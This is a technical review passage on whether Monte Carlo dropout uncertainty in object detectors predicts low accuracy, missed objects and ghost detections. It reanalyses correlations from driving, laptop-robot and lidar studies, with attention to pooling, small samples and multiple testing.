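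Each data point is one image at one dropout rate, with the uncertainty averaged over the objects in the image. The paper does not give the number of images behind each correlation, but r and the p-value together determine it approximately, because the p-value depends only on

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

and on the number of images n. Working backwards gives between about 45 and 575 images per correlation, far fewer than the 7,481 in KITTI or the 50,004 in Berkeley DeepDrive. The number also changes with the dropout rate. For YOLO on Berkeley DeepDrive it is about 160 at a rate of 0.40 and only about 73 at 0.45. Perhaps stronger dropout left more images without the three neighbouring boxes that the grouping algorithm needs. Those images would have no uncertainty value at all, and they would be among the ones where the detector did worst.

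Most coefficients on KITTI and NEXET lie between −0.2 and −0.35. At −0.3, uncertainty accounts for 9 percent of the variation in IoU. If both quantities were normally distributed, the more uncertain of two random images would have the lower IoU about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Object size probably does not explain the negative correlation. Prediction surface grows with box size, and detectors usually fit large objects better, so size alone would tend to make the correlation positive.

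However, IoU doesn't account for missed detections, because an object without a box has no IoU. On KITTI, YOLO had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of only 0.19, so its boxes were mostly right but it missed about four objects in five. Catak, Yue and Ali show a KITTI image in which YOLO found one of seven annotated objects. If the box around that object is well placed and hardly moves between passes, the image has low uncertainty and high IoU despite six missed detections.

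The strongest correlations come from Stanford Cars, the dataset least like driving. Its pictures are small and usually show one large car. Only one car per picture is annotated, so correct boxes around other cars could also inflate the correlation. If YOLO finds the annotated car and another close behind it, the grouping algorithm may merge their boxes into one very uncertain object. The second car's box also overlaps poorly with the only annotation, which lowers the average IoU. The image then has high uncertainty and low measured accuracy, even though YOLO found both cars. Nobody has counted how many pictures this affects, so the −0.78 for YOLO is weak evidence about driving.

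### Six detectors on a laptop-refurbishing robot

Lu and colleagues ran a similar test, with the same nine dropout rates, on the laptop-cleaning robot's six sticker detectors. They used 150 photographs from the Danish Technological Institute, which develops the robot, and another 300 images that they generated with the AI image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which, unlike IoU, also falls when a detector misses stickers. They then calculated Spearman correlations between mAP and all five measures of disagreement.

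| Detector | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Prediction surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | none | −0.312 | −0.277 | −0.476 | −0.461 |
| Faster R-CNN v2 | none | −0.408 | −0.357 | −0.365 | −0.334 |
| RetinaNet | 0.012 (n.s.) | −0.161 | −0.107 | −0.328 | −0.329 |
| RetinaNet v2 | 0.098 (n.s.) | −0.209 | −0.065 | −0.316 | −0.295 |
| SSD300 | none | −0.530 | −0.455 | −0.016 (n.s.) | 0.047 (n.s.) |
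| SSDLite | none | −0.510 | −0.070 | −0.269 | −0.174 |

In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant, and "none" means that no coefficient exists. Excluding variation ratio, 22 of the 24 correlations are negative and significant, and the exceptions are SSD300's two box measures. SSD300 also has the strongest correlation in the table, −0.530 for entropy, so its class scores gave some indication of low accuracy but the movement of its boxes gave none. SSDLite's correlation is much stronger for entropy (−0.510) than for mutual information (−0.070), so very little of its signal seems to come from disagreement between passes, which Monte Carlo dropout is meant to add.

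Variation ratio fails because it only changes when a box's top class changes between passes. The detectors had three classes: sticker, logo and background. Detectors normally discard boxes that look most like background, so the top class can only switch between sticker and logo. Suppose the sticker score is 0.9 in half of the passes and 0.6 in the other half, with the rest going to logo. The mutual information is about 0.09 bits, but the variation ratio is zero because sticker wins every time. In the experiment, the average variation ratio stayed below 0.015 for every detector, dataset and dropout rate. If it is zero for every image, all the images tie and the correlation formula divides by zero. Variation ratio could work better for a road detector that distinguishes cars, vans, trucks and buses, because the top class might switch more often.

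### How pooling dropout rates can create a correlation

Lu and colleagues describe their coefficients as covering "all dropout rates and datasets" but do not explain whether they pooled the data or averaged separate correlations. If they pooled the data, differences in dropout rate could have produced part of the correlation, because a higher rate can both lower a detector's accuracy and raise its uncertainty.

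In an invented example, a team runs a detector on four images at three dropout rates. Each cell gives the uncertainty, then the average precision.

| Dropout rate | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1; 0.90 | 2; 0.94 | 3; 0.88 | 4; 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 5; 0.80 | 6; 0.84 | 7; 0.78 | 8; 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 9; 0.70 | 10; 0.74 | 11; 0.68 | 12; 0.72 |

Within each row, where the dropout rate is fixed, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and accuracy is zero, so uncertainty doesn't help find the images on which the detector does badly. Across all 12 cells the correlation is −0.90, but this only confirms that strong dropout makes the detector less accurate. A car would keep its dropout rate fixed, so the correlation within each row is the relevant one.

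The published numbers suggest pooling across dropout rates but do not prove it. RetinaNet v2's coefficient of −0.065 for mutual information needs about 900 data points to be significant, and there were only 450 images. If this was a single test, it must have covered several dropout rates. But then RetinaNet v2's coefficient of 0.098 for variation ratio, which is further from zero, should also have been significant unless it came from fewer data points.

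Pooling results across dropout rates would matter most for SSD300 and SSDLite, because their uncertainty rose with the rate and their mAP fell, most clearly on the original photographs. SSD300's box measures still showed no correlation, although pooling should have pushed them towards a negative one. The other four detectors' mAP hardly changed with the rate, so dropout explains little of their correlations. Mixing the datasets might explain more, because these detectors were nearly perfect on the original photographs and worse on the generated images. Any difference in average uncertainty between the datasets would then affect the pooled coefficient, just as a difference between dropout rates would.

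In their later robot study, Lu and colleagues found that, for nearly all detectors, two scores for the failures that dropout causes rose consistently with the dropout rate (Spearman correlation of about 1).

Catak, Yue and Ali avoided the pooling problem by testing each dropout rate separately. A related problem remains if researchers measure accuracy with dropout switched on. Dropout then causes some of the errors, and the passes disagree where it does the most damage. This could be why Lu and colleagues found stronger correlations at higher dropout rates. They attribute the increase to the greater uncertainty that dropout introduces. If a car takes its boxes from a normal pass and uses dropout only for the warning, the errors that matter are those the network makes without dropout.

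The damage can be severe in networks that have had little or no training with dropout. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, added dropout to pre-trained versions of Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, then continued training with dropout on. After minimal extra training, the models were so fragile that the dropout rate had to stay near 0.01. Catak, Yue and Ali used rates at least ten times as high with no extra training. Their detectors are older and had dropout in different layers, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in rates is a good reason to repeat their test on detectors retrained with dropout.

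### Difficult images and confident detectors

A dark or crowded image can make a detector both less accurate and less certain, which would produce a correlation even at a fixed dropout rate. That correlation would still be useful to a car, since a warning can help without identifying the cause of an error. But if image difficulty accounts for the whole correlation, a measure of difficulty that needs less computation than 20 passes might predict errors just as well.

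*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) estimates the two types of uncertainty separately, without dropout, for detectors on pedestrian videos. The aleatoric part, which reflects the quality of the data, had correlations with IoU of about −0.3 to −0.7, as strong as most of the coefficients for prediction surface on the driving datasets. Difficulty alone could therefore produce correlations of this size, so a negative correlation with IoU is poor evidence that an uncertainty measure has captured what the model does not know. To show that, researchers would have to compare images of similar difficulty, for example by holding distance, lighting and occlusion constant.

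Uncertainty is a less reliable guide to accuracy when comparing detectors than when comparing images. Lu and colleagues found that both versions of RetinaNet had the lowest entropy and mutual information of the six detectors on the images from Stable Diffusion. Yet both were among the least accurate on those images, with a lower mAP than SSDLite at dropout rates below 0.2.

In a 2025 experiment on driving images, the more accurate of two detectors was also less uncertain. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* compares two copies of YOLOv8 on the annotated nuImages dataset. One copy was trained on the original images and reached a mAP of 0.384. The other was also trained on versions with recoloured objects and reached 0.407. With 10 dropout passes, the second copy's uncertainty was up to 20 percent lower, and the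 gap widened as the dropout rate rose. The comparison at each rate is clear, but two detectors aren't enough to establish a correlation. The recolouring may also have reduced uncertainty and improved accuracy for separate reasons.

### Large sets of images at one dropout rate

The strongest correlations appear when each data point is a whole set of images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, used a RetinaNet vehicle detector with a fixed dropout rate of 0.15. They ran it once normally and once with dropout, paired the boxes from the two runs, and averaged the pairs' overlap to get a "box stability score". A low score corresponds to high uncertainty about the boxes' positions.

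Yang and colleagues drew 250 images from each of ten collections of vehicle images, including KITTI, Cityscapes and BDD100K (Berkeley DeepDrive). They altered each group of 250 in 50 ways, such as changing the brightness, sharpness or rotation, to make 500 sets. Stability and mAP rose together almost in a straight line, with a Spearman correlation above 0.93. Stability accounted for more than 94 percent of the variation in mAP. The researchers had chosen the dropout rate and layers to maximize this figure, but they also tested the fitted line on collections they had left out, where it predicted mAP with a typical error of 2.25 percentage points.

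When Yang and colleagues tried the same with single images and single boxes, they found the correlation "a little weak". The two findings are compatible, because averaging removes the variation between individual images. Suppose uncertainty and error each have a part that all images in a set share, such as the effect of poor light, and a part that varies independently from image to image. If the shared part has variance b and the individual part has variance w, the correlation between averages over m images is

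r = b / (b + w/m)

If w is nine times b, the correlation is 0.10 for single images and about 0.97 for sets of 250. A fleet operator could use such a score to find out whether a detector performs badly in a new city. The score would not help a car much in deciding from one image which of ten boxes to distrust. The driving and sticker experiments have the same limitation on a smaller scale, because they average the uncertainty over each image.

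Yang and colleagues also warn that the relation may not hold when mAP is as low as 1 or 2 percent. The detector then misses so many objects that few boxes remain to compare.

The relation also depends on what makes the images difficult. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, modifying the published code because they could not directly reproduce parts of the original. With the same type of detector and similar alterations to the images, the typical error was 3.11 points, not far from the original result. When they instead fitted the line on images with noise, blur, snow, frost and fog of varying severity, the error on ordinary images rose to 13.50 points. On KITTI, where the detector's true mAP was 42.4 percent, it rose from 7.7 to 23.1 points. However, for a RetinaNet that used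 a transformer to process the image, the error fell from 7.69 to 5.18 points. The same level of instability can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy, and engineers would have to calibrate it for each detector and for the conditions they expect.

Dropout uncertainty may also be informative for networks that drive the car rather than detect objects. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a score that weights a driving network's errors on recorded data by its dropout uncertainty. The score had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with how well the network actually drove, and 0.80 when a deep ensemble supplied the uncertainty. Because the score combines errors with uncertainty, these correlations do not show how much the uncertainty contributes.

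The correlation can also be strong when uncertainty changes very little. Müller and colleagues tested their detectors on COCO-O, which shows everyday objects in unusual forms, from bad-weather photographs to cartoons and tattoos. As the images became less like the training data, mAP dropped sharply, while predictive entropy rose consistently but only slightly. The Spearman correlation could be close to −1, but an alarm would still have to detect that slight rise against the ordinary variation between images.

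## What happens to misses and ghosts as the dropout rate rises, and where is the correlation not significant?

Mean average precision combines missed and ghost objects, so a correlation with it can't show which error uncertainty follows. In *UAMTERS*, Lu and colleagues counted misses and ghosts separately while raising the dropout rate in steps. Both counts rose in all eight detectors. The uncertainty of the missed and ghost objects usually rose too, but in some detectors the trend was not significant, and in two of them part of the trend was downward.

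Robots use these detectors to find faces, screws and stickers, so none of the results come from driving. A miss is still a box that disappears when dropout is on, and a ghost is a box that appears only when dropout is on, regardless of what is actually in the scene.

### Eight detectors and 19 scores

The study is about software testing. In mutation analysis, testers plant faults in a program and count how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, their tests expose. Lu and colleagues use dropout as the planted fault and score a set of images higher the more the detector's output with dropout differs from its output without it. They assume that a more uncertain model fails more often, but a car's designer would want to know whether that is true.

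| Detector | Looks for | Layers with dropout | Images before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuNet and the smaller YuNet-s | faces | last three convolutional layers of the main body | 1,813 |
| YOLOv11 | laptop screws | last three convolutional layers of the main body | 150 |
| Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, two versions each | laptop stickers | last three convolutional layers of the feature pyramid | 450 |
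| SSD300 | laptop stickers | last three layers of the detection head | 450 |

A detector's feature pyramid combines image features at several scales, and its detection head produces the boxes and class scores. Lu and colleagues inserted the dropout into all eight networks after training. The sticker images are the same 450 as in their earlier study. They tested nine dropout rates, from 0.10 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05.

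Two boxes match if they have the same class and an IoU above 0.5. Two of the scores are then simple shares:

miss share = misses / (misses + matches)

ghost share = ghosts / (misses + matches + ghosts)

Suppose a detector finds ten stickers with dropout off. With dropout on, it finds eight of them and adds two boxes elsewhere. The miss share is 2/10, or 0.20, and the ghost share is 2/12, or 0.17. A third score combines misses and ghosts (4/12, or 0.33), and a fourth averages 1 − IoU over the matched pairs, so it grows as the boxes shift.

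The other 15 scores concern uncertainty. Lu and colleagues calculate the five measures of disagreement separately for matched, missed and ghost objects, and each score is the absolute difference between the detector's value with dropout off and its value with dropout on:

score = |U_off − U_on|

With dropout off, all runs give the same output, so U_off is zero for every measure except predictive entropy. For the other four measures, the "change" in uncertainty equals the uncertainty with dropout on.

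### The counts rise, the uncertainty mostly follows

Lu and colleagues pooled each detector's results across all its images, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the dropout rate and each score. In the table, "class uncertainty" covers variation ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information, and "box uncertainty" covers total variance and prediction surface. "n.s." means not significant at the 0.01 level Lu and colleagues chose.

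| Detector | Miss share | Ghost share | Uncertainty of missed objects | Class uncertainty of ghosts | Box uncertainty of ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuNet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.983 |
| YuNet-s | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.917 to 0.950 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.929 to 0.933 | 0.865 to 0.877 | 0.865 to 0.877 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.717 to 0.783 (n.s.) | 0.967 to 0.983 | 0.817 to 0.917 |
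| Faster R-CNN v2 | 0.983 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.950 to 0.983 | 0.833 to 0.950 |
| RetinaNet | 0.800 | 0.983 | 0.450 to 0.467 (n.s.) | 0.933 to 0.950 | 0.900 to 0.933 |
| RetinaNet v2 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.967 to 0.983 | 0.467 (n.s.) and 0.883 |
| SSD300 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.300 to 0.533 (n.s.) | −0.250 and −0.733 (n.s.) |

The rise in misses and ghosts is close to inevitable. At a dropout rate of zero the two outputs are identical, so both counts are zero, and any disturbance can only add to them. The size of the damage is more informative. On average, YuNet lost 50 percent of the faces in photographs with one to three faces. SSD300 lost 27 percent of the stickers in the original photographs, and its ghost share there was 52 percent. YOLOv11 and the four versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet never lost more than 4 percent on any set of images. (These averages probably include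 the DropBlock runs described below.)

SSD300 may be fragile because its dropout is in the head, right before the output. It is the only detector with dropout there. The experiment does not separate the effect of dropout position from that of architecture, so either could explain SSD300's odd results on ghosts.

Dropout at these rates can also do heavy damage outside robotics. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, inserted dropout into already trained networks that estimate a number instead of drawing boxes. Small networks with a single hidden layer tolerated rates up to 0.5. In a convolutional network that counts people in a crowd, the error grew exponentially over the same range, so they had to keep the rate between 0.001 and 0.01.

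At such low rates the passes hardly differ, so the uncertainty comes out far smaller than the actual errors. Ledda and colleagues correct this by multiplying every variance by one constant:

C = (1/N) Σₙ εₙ² / σₙ²

where εₙ is the error on example n of a validation set and σₙ² is the variance between passes. The need for C shows that the size of the uncertainty depends heavily on the rate the engineer picks. Multiplying by a constant can't change which predictions rank as most uncertain, however, so it can't turn a poor warning into a good one.

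Most surprisingly, the two YuNet detectors' ghosts moved about more from pass to pass as the dropout rate rose, but their class uncertainty fell at every step. Lu and colleagues describe the class predictions as "relatively stable". The correlation of −1.000 means the fall was consistent, but it may have been very small, since Spearman correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. The ghosts at a rate of 0.50 also differ from those at 0.10. If the additional ghosts have steadier class scores, average class uncertainty falls even if no individual ghost becomes more certain.

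### Why 0.717 is not significant

The text of *UAMTERS* gives p above 0.05 for the missed objects of both Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, but its results table gives about 0.2 for RetinaNet and 0.013 to 0.030 for Faster R-CNN. The table must be right, because the p-value follows from the correlation and the number of points. Faster R-CNN's correlations are therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level, though not at the stricter 0.01 level.

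Each correlation rests on nine points, one per dropout rate. With nine points and no ties, the formula for Spearman correlation reduces to

ρ = 1 − Σd²/120

so a single swap of two neighbouring settings lowers ρ from 1 to 0.983. To get a p-value, Lu and colleagues evidently used the t formula that also gives the p-value of a Pearson correlation. For ρ = 0.717 it gives

t = 0.717 × √(7 / (1 − 0.717²)) ≈ 2.72

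and p ≈ 0.030, as in their table. By this method, nine points need a correlation of at least 0.798 to be significant at 0.01, according to Palomar College's *Critical values for Pearson's Correlation table (r table)*.

The t formula is only an approximation for ranks, and the scientific computing library SciPy comes with a warning that the resulting p-value is accurate only for more than about 500 observations. For small samples, SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* recommends a permutation test, which goes through the possible orders (362,880 for nine settings) and counts how many would give a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives the exact limit for nine points as 0.833.

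On that stricter limit, the correlations for RetinaNet's miss share (0.800), the variation ratio of its matched objects (0.800) and the total variance of Faster R-CNN's ghosts (0.817) are no longer significant. The exact test also slightly weakens Faster R-CNN's best result for missed objects. In WPI's *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation*, 0.9 percent of random orders reach 0.783 or more, so the two-sided p-value is 0.018, not 0.013.

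A correlation of 0.717 is strong by most standards, but it is not significant here because there are so few points. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.94. The same correlation across 14 dropout rates would have been significant, since York's limit for 14 points is 0.679. RetinaNet's 0.450 is much less clear, with an interval from about −0.33 to 0.86, so the data are consistent with a strong positive relation, no relation or a weak negative one.

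The correlation between uncertainty and misses is significant for RetinaNet v2 (0.867) but not for Faster R-CNN (0.717). With nine data points each, a difference this large could easily be chance, so the results do not show that uncertainty follows misses in some architectures and not in others.

Testing more photographs would make each of the nine points more accurate but would not add more points. That might still help, because Faster R-CNN lost almost no stickers in the original photographs and only 1.5 and 2.5 percent in the two sets of generated images. An average over so few lost objects varies a lot between dropout rates. But the small number of losses can't be the whole explanation, since Faster R-CNN v2 lost only slightly more and still had a correlation of 1.000. Counting every photograph at every rate as a separate point would produce smaller p-values, but it would exaggerate the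 evidence in the same way as treating consecutive video frames as independent.

### 152 tests without a correction

With 19 scores and eight detectors, the study includes 152 correlation tests for dropout alone. Lu and colleagues call 134 of them significant and mention no correction for multiple testing. If the dropout rate had no effect on any score, about 1.5 of the 152 tests would be expected to have p-values below 0.01. Chance therefore can't explain the overall pattern, though it could explain one or two results near that threshold.

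The Holm–Bonferroni correction is strict with so few points. Applied to exact p-values at the 0.01 level, it leaves 81 of the 152 results significant, namely those whose points are in perfect order or have one neighbouring pair swapped. Only four of the eight correlations for miss share and five of the eight for ghost share remain significant. But all 16 are at least 0.80, and the agreement between detectors is much better evidence than any one p-value. The fall in class uncertainty for YuNet's ghosts also remains significant, so it isn't an accident of running many tests.

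The 18 results that miss the 0.01 level are not scattered at random:

| Detector | Scores that are not significant | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | all five measures for missed objects | 5 |
| RetinaNet | all five measures for missed objects | 5 |
| RetinaNet v2 | total variance of ghosts | 1 |
| SSD300 | all five measures for ghosts, both box measures for matched objects | 7 |

These 18 failures amount to far fewer separate ones, because scores from the same runs of the same detector tend to rise and fall together. The five measures for missed objects also measure nearly the same thing. For both Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, four of the five have exactly the same correlation.

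### Are the scores measuring uncertainty?

For every detector and set of images, four of the five scores for missed objects have the same average to three decimal places. On photographs with one to three faces, for example, YuNet's average score is 0.606 for variation ratio, mutual information, total variance and prediction surface. These measures have different units, including bits and square pixels, so their averages should not match this closely, even after rescaling.

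A likely explanation is that the software enters a fixed value, such as 1, for an object without a box, which has no class scores or coordinates. The four measures that are zero with dropout off would then give |0 − 1| = 1 for such an object. Predictive entropy, which starts above zero, would give a little less. The entropy score is indeed no higher than the other four for any detector or set of images.

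Other results also suggest this. YuNet has only one class, "face", so its variation ratio should be zero. For matched faces it averages between 0.21 and 0.48 on the three sets of photographs, close to the share of faces that YuNet missed on each. Across all detectors and sets of images, the variation ratio of matched objects is within 0.03 of the miss share in 22 of 23 cases. YuNet's overlap score, the average of 1 − IoU, is also too high. It reaches 0.58, but it should stay below 0.5 because every matched pair has an IoU above 0.5. Counting each missed face as an overlap of zero would produce about that value.

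If this reading is correct, several "uncertainty" scores rise with the dropout rate mainly because the misses do. The correlation of 0.717 would then be little evidence of whether Faster R-CNN was uncertain about the stickers it missed. Lu and colleagues have published their code, so others can check. Counting an absent box as disagreement is sensible, because otherwise an object found in only three of 20 passes can look perfectly certain. But a score that counts absent boxes can't also be independent evidence that uncertainty accompanies misses.

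### Hard objects leave the average

The box measures for matched objects behaved differently. In the five detectors that lost few objects, both total variance and prediction surface rose with the dropout rate, with almost perfect correlations (0.983 to 1.000). In YuNet and YuNet-s, prediction surface fell as the rate rose (−0.950). In SSD300, both measures tended to fall, but neither correlation was significant (−0.783 for total variance and −0.283 for prediction surface).

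Lu and colleagues found that the matched set shrank as the dropout rate increased. They suggest that the detector misses hard objects first, so the matched set is left with easy objects, whose boxes hardly move.

An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a detector finds eight easy objects, each with a total variance of 10, and two hard ones, each with a total variance of 60.

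| | Easy objects | Hard objects | Average of matched objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate 0.1 | eight, at 10 each | two, at 60 each | 20 |
| Dropout rate 0.5 | eight, at 15 each | both lost | 15 |

The boxes around the easy objects have become less stable and the detector no longer finds the hard objects, yet the average uncertainty has dropped by a quarter.

The published numbers fit this account quite well, because the three detectors with falling box measures are the same three that lost many objects. But the account doesn't explain why total variance rose, with a correlation of 1.000, for the same matched faces on which YuNet's prediction surface fell. YuNet's average scores on both measures are above 0.89 for every set of photographs, apparently on a scale that ends at 1, so neither had much room to change and a tiny drift could determine the sign of the correlation.

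The same effect could mislead an engineer who keeps the dropout rate fixed. In heavy rain, a detector might miss distant pedestrians and report only nearby cars, whose boxes vary little between dropout passes. The average uncertainty of the remaining boxes could then fall as the detector gets worse.

### Dropping blocks instead of single units

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DropBlock, which switches off squares of neighbouring activations. They combined the nine rates with squares 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 positions wide, giving 45 settings per detector. Increasing the square size appeared to do more damage than increasing the rate.

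Because two quantities vary, the multiple correlation coefficient R replaces Spearman correlation. R is the ordinary correlation between a score and its best prediction from a weighted sum of rate and square size. With 45 settings, an R of about 0.44 is significant at the 0.01 level, compared with 0.80 for nine settings of ordinary dropout.

The scores' correlations with missed objects are now significant in every detector. R is between 0.927 and 0.929 for Faster R-CNN and between 0.819 and 0.825 for RetinaNet, far above the threshold for significance with 45 settings. This supports the view that Faster R-CNN's correlations were not significant earlier because there was too little data, although DropBlock is a different disturbance and may have made the detector miss more stickers.

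Ghosts remain less predictable. The seven DropBlock results out of 152 that are not significant all concern ghosts. Five are for RetinaNet v2, including the ghost share (R = 0.432, p = 0.013), and the other two are the prediction surface of ghosts in YuNet and YuNet-s. SSD300's ghost scores all became significant, with R between 0.495 and 0.718.

R is never negative, so a score that falls steadily as the disturbance grows gets as high an R as one that rises. YuNet's R of 0.831 for the variation ratio of ghosts could therefore reflect the same decline as under ordinary dropout, and SSD300's new results don't show that its ghosts became more uncertain.

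### Deliberate noise and natural failures

Raising the dropout rate shows how much disturbance a detector tolerates. If the detector loses an object at a rate of 0.10, the detection probably depends on a few units, while an object it still finds at 0.50 is supported by many. Darkness or blur would plausibly also make the detector lose the first object sooner, because they weaken some of the same activations. Lu and colleagues did not test this, and the faults that dropout introduces do not always resemble natural ones.

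Software engineers have long relied on such a resemblance. In ordinary programs, tests that expose small planted faults also tend to expose real ones. Researchers applied the idea to neural networks "without experimental verification" (*TensorMutation*, 2026). Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, made the first direct comparison of planted and real faults in these networks, using real faults from four public collections. They trained several copies each of the faulty, repaired and deliberately altered networks, and checked whether the same test inputs exposed both the real and the planted fault.

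Faults planted before training, for example by mislabeling data or changing the training program, resembled the real bugs significantly more than faults planted in a finished network. Dropout added after training belongs to the less realistic type and is close to one of its standard forms, which blocks chosen neurons. Engineers plant faults in finished networks largely because it is fast. Ahmed and colleagues cite a comparison in which this took about 1/150 of the time needed for faults that require retraining. But the real bugs in their collections were mistakes in code, data or training, not failures of a well-trained detector on difficult images, so the finding about realism is only a general warning about planted faults.

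Adjusting the dropout rate may give better uncertainty estimates than fixing it. *Rate-In* (2024) describes dropout at prediction time as "controlled noise injection" and sets the rate for each layer and each input according to how much information the dropout destroys. In tests on artificial data and medical images, the adjusted rates gave better calibrated uncertainty than fixed rates. This method would avoid severely degrading a sensitive detector such as SSD300 with a rate that barely affects RetinaNet, but engineers would still have to compare the resulting uncertainty with real errors.

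The experiment on the robots leaves out those real errors by design. In *UAMTERS*, a pedestrian whom the detector overlooks with dropout off can never count as a miss, and a shadow that it mistakes for a person both with dropout off and with dropout on counts as a match. At the start, Lu and colleagues discarded the images needed to check whether the passes disagree more when the detector is wrong.

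## Are ghost objects more uncertain than real ones?

In driving data, ghost objects tend to be more uncertain than accurately placed boxes around real vehicles, but not clearly more so than badly placed ones. The uncertainties of correct and false detections also overlap heavily, so a threshold that keeps nearly all real objects also keeps many false boxes. The driving studies compare a detector's boxes with human annotations, so a false detection is an actual error, unlike in the robot experiments.

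### Two early lidar studies

Feng and colleagues published an early report of uncertain ghost objects in 2018. Their lidar detector finds vehicles in a bird's-eye view divided into 10-centimetre cells. They trained it on 9,918 frames from 29 KITTI drives and tested it on 2,010 frames from six others. The detector reported a vehicle wherever the average score over 40 dropout passes was above 0.5.

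They then sorted the detections by IoU. Average predictive entropy, mutual information and total variance all fell as IoU rose. In a plot of individual detections, boxes with an IoU above 0.8 mostly had low entropy and mutual information. Boxes with an IoU below 0.1, which are close to ghosts in the strict sense, generally had higher values, but those values varied widely.

The contrast looks so clear partly because the plots leave out the middle. F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, can be written as

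F1 = 2 × correct boxes / (reported boxes + real objects)

A stricter IoU requirement changes only the number of boxes counted as correct, so F1 falls in proportion to that number. With dropout, the detector's F1 was 0.732 when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.1, 0.625 at 0.5 and 0.042 at 0.8. Of the boxes that reached 0.1, therefore, about 85 percent reached 0.5 but only about 6 percent reached 0.8. The plots compare ghosts with the boxes that reached 0.8, but an alarm would also have to distinguish ghosts from less accurate boxes that still count as correct.

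Under the heading "Qualitative Observations", Feng and colleagues write that ghosts often had high classification uncertainty, but they support this only with selected scenes. They don't report the number of ghosts, the share with high uncertainty or a statistical test. Ranking the reported boxes by entropy also adds nothing to ranking them by averaged score, because with only two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, the box with the lower score always has the higher entropy. Mutual information could add something, but they found that it behaved much like entropy.

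Like ghosts, vans and trucks often had high classification uncertainty. Boxes with odd proportions, such as one that was tall but very short in length, had high uncertainty about their position. A filter that deletes uncertain boxes could therefore delete a real truck along with the ghosts.

Feng and colleagues attribute all these cases to gaps in the training data, which contained few large vehicles and no ghosts. This explanation is convincing for trucks but less so for ghosts. The training frames presumably contained many walls and bushes, which the network learned to treat as background. A bush produces a ghost when its lidar points resemble those of a vehicle, and the training data may well have contained similar points.

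*Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (Wirges, Reith-Braun and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to pedestrians and cyclists. Its detector also works on a view from above, with layers for the number, height and intensity of the lidar points in each cell. The team used a dropout rate of 0.2 and 15 passes, after finding that the estimates stabilized at about ten. They tried dropout just before the fully connected layers and in all layers of the detector's second stage.

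Above an IoU of 0.1, uncertainty again fell as IoU rose, but below 0.1 the average epistemic uncertainty about the box was low. Wirges and colleagues attributed this to false positives, which did not seem to have higher epistemic uncertainty than badly placed boxes around real objects. Aleatoric uncertainty did not drop in this range, which they took as a sign that false positives have very high sensor uncertainty.

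| | Feng and colleagues | Wirges and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | vehicles | cars, pedestrians and cyclists |
| Dropout rate and passes | 0.5; 40 | 0.2; 15 |
| Box description | 24 corner coordinates | position, length, width and angle |
| Uncertainty in the ghost finding | classification | box |
| Ghosts compared with | accurate boxes | badly placed boxes |
| Evidence | examples and plots | averages by IoU |

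The two findings are mostly compatible. A ghost's class can be more uncertain than that of an accurately detected car, even if its box varies no more than a badly placed one. The studies seem to disagree about box uncertainty, though, because Feng and colleagues also found large total variance for detections with an IoU below 0.1.

The mix of classes could explain this. In the 2019 study, pedestrians and cyclists had more uncertain boxes than cars, and the same placement error lowers IoU more for small objects. A sideways error of 30 centimetres reduces IoU to 0.33 for a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide, but only to 0.68 for a car 1.6 metres wide. The badly placed boxes may therefore have included many pedestrians, whose boxes were uncertain anyway, while many of the ghosts may have been car-sized. Feng and colleagues' detector looked only for vehicles, so a mix of classes could not have affected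 their results in this way.

Training might also keep the boxes of ghosts steady in such detectors. A detector of the Faster R-CNN type learns to adjust boxes only from regions that contain a real object, so training doesn't teach it to vary the box when there is no object. When it mistakes a hedge for a car, it may predict a box of typical car size in every pass. The network does, however, learn to classify from background regions as well.

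Wirges and colleagues suspected that dropout underestimated the epistemic uncertainty. They drew an outline around each detection to cover 95 percent of the estimated spread, and the outline often failed to enclose the real object when the detection was inaccurate. The uncertainty also didn't rank ghosts above badly placed boxes, although a measure that is too small everywhere can still rank boxes correctly.

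### Later tests with 3D detectors

Newer detectors have replaced both of these networks, and later tests are less favourable to dropout. In *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), Pitropov, Huang and colleagues separated ghosts (IoU below 0.1) from badly placed boxes. They added dropout at a rate of 0.5 to two lidar detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, trained them on KITTI and ran four passes. They compared dropout with an ensemble of four separately trained networks and with MIMO, a single network that produces two sets of predictions in one pass.

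They scored each method by the probability it gave to the right answer, which for a ghost is "background". The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the boxes, so lower is better. The percentages in the table are these scores converted back into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

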